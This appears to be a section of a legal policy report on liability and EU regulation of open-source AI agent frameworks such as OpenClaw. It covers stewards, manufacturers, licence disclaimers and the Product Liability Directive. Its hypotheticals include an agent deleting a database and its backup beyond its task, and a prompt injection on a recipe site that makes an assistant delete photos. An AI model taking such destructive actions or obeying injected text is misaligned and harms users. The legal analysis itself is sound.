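| Party | Likely status | How doubtful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lone maintainer who takes donations | No duties | Hardly, if the donations are voluntary |
| The same person selling a hosted version | Probably no duties | Very |
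| The OpenClaw Foundation | Probably a steward | Somewhat |
| Microsoft, with Scout | Manufacturer of any software that customers install | Somewhat |
| A firm running OpenClaw internally | No duties | Hardly, unless it supplies the software to others |

Suppose Ana publishes a free agent framework and charges customers €10 a month to use a copy hosted on her server. Orrick and another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, report that the Act generally doesn't cover software that customers only access remotely. On that reading, Ana is selling a service and isn't the manufacturer of a product. A separate EU cybersecurity law, NIS 2, covers cloud services, but it generally applies only to medium-sized and larger companies.

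If Ana's customers have to install an app to use the service, the app is a product and she is its manufacturer. Her duties then also cover the processing on her server that the app depends on. She could also become the manufacturer of the free framework if she gives it away mainly to sell the hosted service. Some users may only want the free framework while others go on to buy the service, and it is hard to say where a regulator would draw the line. Ana would need legal advice before she earned her first €10, a real expense for somebody who only wants to pay for a server.

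The OpenClaw Foundation fits most of the definition of a steward. It is a legal person, it employs engineers to work on OpenClaw, and companies that build products on the code contribute to its development. Its location in the United States doesn't exempt it. Steinberger's control creates some doubt, because if he holds the publishing rights personally, the foundation could argue that it only supports his project. That argument is weak, because an organisation can be a steward without making every decision, but an authority would want to see the documents.

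OpenAI's position is less certain. A donor doesn't become a steward just by giving money, but OpenAI also pays the person in charge. OpenAI would have a stronger case that it has no duties if someone else had the final say over releases.

Under the Act, Microsoft is the manufacturer of any part of Scout that its customers install, and must check the OpenClaw code in that part. If Scout ran entirely on Microsoft's own servers, the Act would probably not cover it as a product. Microsoft has no duties for the patches it contributes to OpenClaw itself, even though it must check the same code when customers install it as part of Scout. It also has no duties for hosting OpenClaw's code on GitHub and its packages on npm.

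The firm that runs OpenClaw for its own staff and the bank with a private copy of AutoGen do not supply the software to others, so they have no duties under the Act, even if they change the code. Neither has to report flaws it finds to the original project, although both might benefit from doing so. If the firm gave its modified version to customers as part of a paid product, it would become a manufacturer.

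### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, applies to open-source agent frameworks mainly according to how people use them. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless someone supplies or uses them for a purpose the law classes as high-risk, for a prohibited practice, or in a way that triggers its transparency rules, such as the requirement that people know when they are talking to a machine. A company that turned OpenClaw into a tool for ranking job applicants could therefore have extensive duties, while the volunteers who wrote the framework would normally have none. Companies that train large models have separate duties. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk product that demonstrably meets that Act's security requirements also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity rules. The Commission has left other questions about how the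 two laws interact for possible later guidance.

### Criticism from industry and foundations

The Eclipse Foundation, which supports hundreds of open-source projects, objects that the Act assumes a steward imposes policies on its projects. In practice, many projects write their own security policies, and the foundation coordinates the work and provides infrastructure. A foundation that started giving orders to its volunteers might lose them. The Act leaves some room for projects to keep writing their own policies, because a steward's policy only has to "foster" good practice and may take account of the steward's legal and organisational arrangements. A foundation could presumably adopt the policies its projects already have, but it would then be answering to the authorities for rules it can't enforce.

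Other projects have nobody who could take the role. CPANSec told the Commission that no organisation in the Perl ecosystem naturally fits the definition of a steward. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) responds to this kind of worry in its advice for stewards, saying that not every project needs one. That is legally correct and a relief for volunteers, but for users it means that a component can be very widely used without any organisation having to write a policy or report an attack. Only the companies that build it into their products then have duties.

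The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an industry group, reports that the Commission adopted several of its suggestions in the final guidance, but complains that the guidance doesn't exempt organisations that give a project only incidental support. A company that lends an engineer to OpenClaw for a few hours a week might worry about becoming a steward. This seems unlikely, because the definition requires systematic, sustained support that ensures the software's viability. Cautious lawyers could still advise companies to stop helping, which the Commission could have prevented by adding a sentence or two to the guidance.

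Many of the people affected by the Act are unfamiliar with it, including 66% of respondents to a 2026 Linux Foundation survey, up from 62% the year before. The figure was nearly 72% in the United States and Canada, where the OpenClaw Foundation and many of the companies that build on its code are based. The small rise may only mean that the survey reached different people, but familiarity hadn't improved as the first deadline approached.

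The Act also creates work that it does not fund. Each company that builds on OpenClaw has to examine it, and if fifty of them send the maintainers the same questionnaire, the maintainers will have less time to fix flaws. Article 25 partly addresses this by letting the Commission set up voluntary programmes in which someone assesses a piece of open-source software once and every manufacturer can use the result. Companies that depend on the software could pay for the assessment.

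The European Commission also plans an Open Source Maintenance Instrument. In an annex to *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy*, it proposes to measure how many of the open-source components on a list of critical dependencies the instrument supports, and to count new stewardship organisations in the EU. An American foundation wouldn't add to that count, but OpenClaw could perhaps qualify for support if enough European organisations came to depend on it.

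The Act does not require a manufacturer to pay the people whose code it sells. A company can meet its duties by testing OpenClaw privately and sending fixes upstream for the maintainers to deal with. If the maintainers have no time to review those fixes, the company's customers will be protected, but everyone who installed the free version will have to wait for them.

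## Liability for damage caused by free software

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, authorities can fine a company that sells insecure software, but the fine doesn't compensate a customer whose files an agent has destroyed. The customer has to claim compensation separately, and the developers have usually disclaimed all liability in the licence.

### The MIT licence's disclaimer

OpenClaw's developers publish it under the MIT licence. The licence's last paragraph provides the software "as is", without any warranty, and states that the authors and copyright holders are not liable for any claim or damages, whether based on contract, tort (the law of wrongful harm) or anything else. The paragraph is in capitals because American sales law requires some disclaimers to be conspicuous.

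The disclaimer is aimed at people who receive the software under the licence. Someone who installed OpenClaw with a single command may never have seen it and could argue that they never agreed to it. That argument is weak because the licence is also their only permission to copy the code, and a court would probably not let them keep the permission and reject the terms.

Even a user who agreed to a disclaimer of liability keeps some rights. German law doesn't let standard terms exclude liability for gross negligence, and courts in many American states refuse to enforce such exclusions too. A maintainer who knew that a release would wipe users' disks and published it anyway could therefore be liable despite the disclaimer. Ordinary mistakes, such as OpenClaw's faulty releases in April, are much less serious.

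The person at the top of the gym's waiting list never received a copy of OpenClaw or accepted its licence. Two people can't sign away a third person's right to sue, so the disclaimer probably doesn't bind that person. But an injured stranger still needs a law that makes somebody liable.

### What the EU's new directive covers

The EU's 1985 law on defective products left it unclear whether software counted as a product. Its replacement, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers software whether people install it or use it over the internet, but excludes bare source code, which the legislators class as information. This exclusion may matter for ClawHub, where many skills are only text, because a court would have to decide whether a page of instructions to an agent is information or a program.

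The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) made the start date a day earlier. Older products stay under the old rules unless the manufacturer changes them substantially. A redesign on the scale of OpenClaw 2.0 might count as a substantial change, but a routine bug fix wouldn't.

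A claimant under the Directive has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was at fault. Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. The examples below assume a defective agent that a company supplied commercially.

| What the agent does | Does the Directive cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Deletes family photos that exist nowhere else | Yes |
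| Overheats a smart home and ruins the floor | Yes |
| Deletes a shop's customer database | No, because the data has a professional use |
| Sends private mail to a stranger | No, though data protection law may apply |
| Books an unwanted trip for €900 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Publishes an attack on a named person | Only for medically recognised psychological harm |

Compensation is more limited for data than for other property. If a defective product destroys a laptop that a freelancer uses for both work and private life, the product's maker has to pay for the laptop, but the maker owes nothing if the product deletes a file used for both. There is usually no loss to compensate if the owner can restore the data from a backup for free.

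The Directive therefore doesn't cover much of the harm that agents have done or threatened in this report's cases. Security researchers warn most about leaked mail and stolen keys, and neither is a type of damage it lists. The companies that sell agents built on OpenClaw also aim mainly at businesses, whose data the Directive doesn't cover.

### Free software and the companies that build it in

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, a test much like the Cyber Resilience Act's. Charging a price or collecting personal data for advertising ends the exclusion, while supply by a non-profit is in principle not commercial. The OpenClaw Foundation probably qualifies because it is a charity that gives its software away. The Commission's July guidance on commercial activity interprets only the Cyber Resilience Act, so a court could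 interpret the term differently under the Directive.

A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. Microsoft, for example, would be liable for a defect in OpenClaw's code that made Scout unsafe. It couldn't rely on the MIT licence to avoid liability to an injured customer, because Article 15 forbids contract terms that limit liability towards the injured person. It also couldn't recover the compensation from OpenClaw's volunteers under the Directive, since they aren't liable.

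A small company that sells a component is in a weaker position than a volunteer because it is liable to injured people, and a company that built the component into its own product can try to recover any compensation it pays them. The Directive lets small software firms prevent such recovery claims by having their customers waive them in the contract. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025) note in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, a law firm's survey updated in August 2026, that the German and Slovak drafts left this rule out. Germany's government considered it unnecessary because ordinary contract law already allows such waivers.

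The Directive also covers some people whom the Cyber Resilience Act probably does not, such as a maintainer who charges for a hosted copy of her own framework. Under the Directive, she is the manufacturer of a product, so if a defect in it destroys a customer's photos, she has to compensate the customer, however small her business is.

People who install OpenClaw for free usually still pay a company for the model. The European Parliament and Council count AI systems as products, and they let an injured person claim against the maker of a component that someone else built in, if the component is itself a product. A user could therefore try to claim from Anthropic or OpenAI for a defective model, even though the framework around it is exempt. It is unclear whether a model accessed over the internet counts as a separate product, and the user would also have to show that the fault was in the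 model and not in OpenClaw.

### Proving that an agent was defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. Suppose a company sells a home assistant built on OpenClaw, and hidden text on a recipe site makes the assistant delete a customer's photo archive.

The company might point to its terms of use, which warn that the model can be manipulated. According to the Directive's recitals, a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. The company also can't blame the person who wrote the hidden text, because a third party's act doesn't reduce its liability. It can blame the customer for ignoring a security update that would have prevented the damage, and a court may then reduce or refuse the award.

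The company could also try the "development risk" defence, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This shouldn't work for prompt injection, because everyone in the field knows about it, even though nobody has a complete cure. The company's better argument is that the public can't expect an agent to resist every attack, just as it can't expect a lock to resist every burglar. A judge would then have to decide how much resistance is enough, and might ask why the assistant could delete an archive without asking its owner.

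Customers can seldom find out what went wrong inside an agent, so the Directive makes it easier for them to prove a defect. Once a customer has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The court presumes a defect if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act's requirement of secure default settings could be such a rule. If the case is still too complex to prove, the customer needs to show only that a defect was likely. The company can contest each presumption. It can also ask for the customer's evidence, which matters when an agent keeps its logs on the customer's computer.

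Liability is harder to determine when someone steals the right to publish a company's software. A company in Cline's position could argue that it never put the malicious version on the market, because a thief did. The recitals support an exemption for a product that left the manufacturing process against the maker's will. A customer could reply that the earlier version was defective because it accepted updates from anyone with a stolen token. Both arguments are reasonable. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first judgments will show when software errors lead to compensation.

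### Which countries have adopted it

The EU's Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must adopt by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an overview by the law firm Reed Smith, describes each state's progress as of late summer.

| Progress by late summer 2026 | Member states |
| --- | --- |
| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
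| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since joined the first group. The Bundestag, its lower house, passed the law in October, after scheduling a vote for the 8th (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). Nicolas reports that the law takes effect on 9 December and exempts open-source software outside business activity, as the Directive requires. The Netherlands was further behind. Its ministers were still answering a parliamentary committee's questions about the bill on 3 September, in the government's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2026).

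In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person can't rely on the Directive itself against a company. They would have to sue under the existing national law, where the treatment of software has long been uncertain, or sue the state for adopting the new law late.

### The United States

American law has no equivalent of the Directive. Most states hold businesses strictly liable for defective products they sell or distribute, but courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. That may be changing for commercial AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed to the extent that they concerned the design of its app. A volunteer who gives code away isn't in the business of selling anything, so a claim against one would normally have to rest on negligence.

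To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it. The duty is the hardest part to prove against volunteer developers, because American courts have no settled rule that someone who publishes free code owes a duty to the strangers who run it. Under the closest general principle, someone who takes on a service for others, even unpaid, and performs it carelessly can be liable if others relied on the service or the carelessness increased their danger. But American courts usually state this principle as covering physical harm, which an agent that handles mail and calendars rarely causes.

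The economic loss rule is a second barrier. In most states, a claimant can't recover purely financial losses through negligence unless the defendant also injured a person or damaged property. The rule exists because financial losses spread without limit. One faulty update could cost millions of businesses a day's income, more than any defendant could pay. It's unclear whether deleting data counts as damaging property. In insurance disputes, a federal court in Arizona treated lost computer settings as physical damage in 2000, while a federal appeals court decided in 2003 that data isn't tangible property.

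OpenClaw's volunteers may also have gained some protection when the foundation took over. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields unpaid volunteers of non-profit organisations from liability for ordinary negligence in their work for the organisation. It doesn't shield the organisation itself or its paid staff, so the foundation and its employees are easier to hold liable than a volunteer who reviews patches.

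### One deleted database under three arrangements

Suppose Ana owns an online bicycle shop in Germany and tells an agent to remove duplicate customer records. The agent deletes the whole database and then the backup. Rebuilding the records costs €8,000, and the shop loses €12,000 in orders.

If Ana installed OpenClaw herself, she will probably bear the full €20,000. The Directive excludes the free software and the professional data, and the licence disclaims liability for everything short of gross negligence. She could seek compensation from the company that supplied the model, but she would have to show that it broke its contract, and such contracts usually limit what the company owes. Losing customers' personal data also counts as a breach under EU data protection law, and she has to report it within 72 hours unless the loss is unlikely to put those customers at risk.

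If Ana bought the agent from a vendor for €50 a month, the Directive still doesn't help her, but she has a contract. If its terms limit the vendor's liability to one year's fees, she would recover €600, or 3% of her loss, even if the vendor was clearly at fault. German courts review standard terms between businesses and might strike out the limit, but American courts would more often enforce it.

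If Ana is an employee and her employer provided the agent, the employer bears the loss. Under German law, an employee who was only slightly negligent does not have to pay anything. The employer is then in the same position as Ana in one of the first two cases, depending on where it got the agent. If the database belonged to a client, the client could claim against the employer, which is responsible for its staff's work.

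| Arrangement | Who pays for the customer database | Who pays if the agent deletes family photos instead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana installed it herself | Ana | Ana, unless she can prove that the model was defective |
| Ana bought it | The vendor up to the contract's limit, then Ana | The vendor, in full, if the agent was defective |
| Ana's employer provided it | The employer, which may recover part from a vendor | The vendor, if there is one and the agent was defective |

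Only the private customer who bought an agent has a strong claim among the people in the table. Ana's shop would do better to spend money on a backup the agent can't reach than on a lawyer.

### Who should pay

In its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* of March 2023, the Biden administration proposed to make software companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions. It wanted Congress to stop companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, and to protect those that follow secure development practices. It did not want to hold open-source developers responsible when their components end up in commercial products. Congress did not pass such a law before the administration left office.

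The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma defends a similar division in *Tragedy of the Digital Commons* (2023). She describes open-source software as infrastructure that companies profit from while leaving much of its upkeep to volunteers, and argues that the law should make those companies contribute to its security. This has an advantage over compensation alone, because paying for a second maintainer can prevent the damage.

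There is also an economic argument for making vendors pay for damage. If one customer in 10,000 loses €20,000 each year, a vendor can cover the losses by adding €2 to each customer's annual bill. At the same rate, the maintainers of a free framework with four million users would face €8 million a year in claims, and they would have to stop publishing it because they have no customer payments to cover them.

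But vendor liability doesn't help people who install the free version. Some of them freely accepted the risk, as Steinberger's defenders could fairly point out, but others installed it because they were invited to. Steinberger has said he wants to build an agent that even his mother could use, and he can't also expect people like her to have studied a security policy. The maintainers choose the defaults, and they are often the only people who know about a flaw that a researcher has reported privately. These are ordinary reasons for a duty of care, and it's hard to see why giving the software away should cancel all of them.

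An English case shows how such a duty might arise. Tulip Trading, a company belonging to Craig Wright, said hackers had left it unable to access about 111,000 bitcoin, and it wanted the developers of bitcoin software to write code that would restore its access. In 2023 the Court of Appeal ruled that developers who control such software might owe duties to the people whose money depends on it, and that the question should go to trial. Tulip dropped the claim before trial. The case also shows the risk of a broad duty, since the developers faced an enormous claim from a company they had never dealt with, and denied having the control that the claim depended on.

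A narrower duty would avoid most of that. It could require maintainers to warn users promptly about serious flaws they know of, and forbid them to advertise software as safe for beginners when they know it isn't. The number of users would be a poor trigger for the duty because maintainers can't control it. Lasse Collin, for example, never asked so many people to depend on xz. A better test would be whether an organisation has paid staff and promotes its software to the public, because such an organisation has chosen to seek users and can buy insurance. Under that test, the duty would apply to the OpenClaw Foundation but not to its volunteers.

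A duty to warn would still leave Ana with her loss if the maintainers had not known about the fault. Where nobody is liable, the Directive allows member states to set up schemes to compensate people in her position who have lost private data, preferably without public money. A small levy on companies that sell products built on open-source agents could fund such a scheme. The scheme would have to exclude losses that a simple backup would have prevented, because otherwise careful operators would pay for the losses of careless ones.
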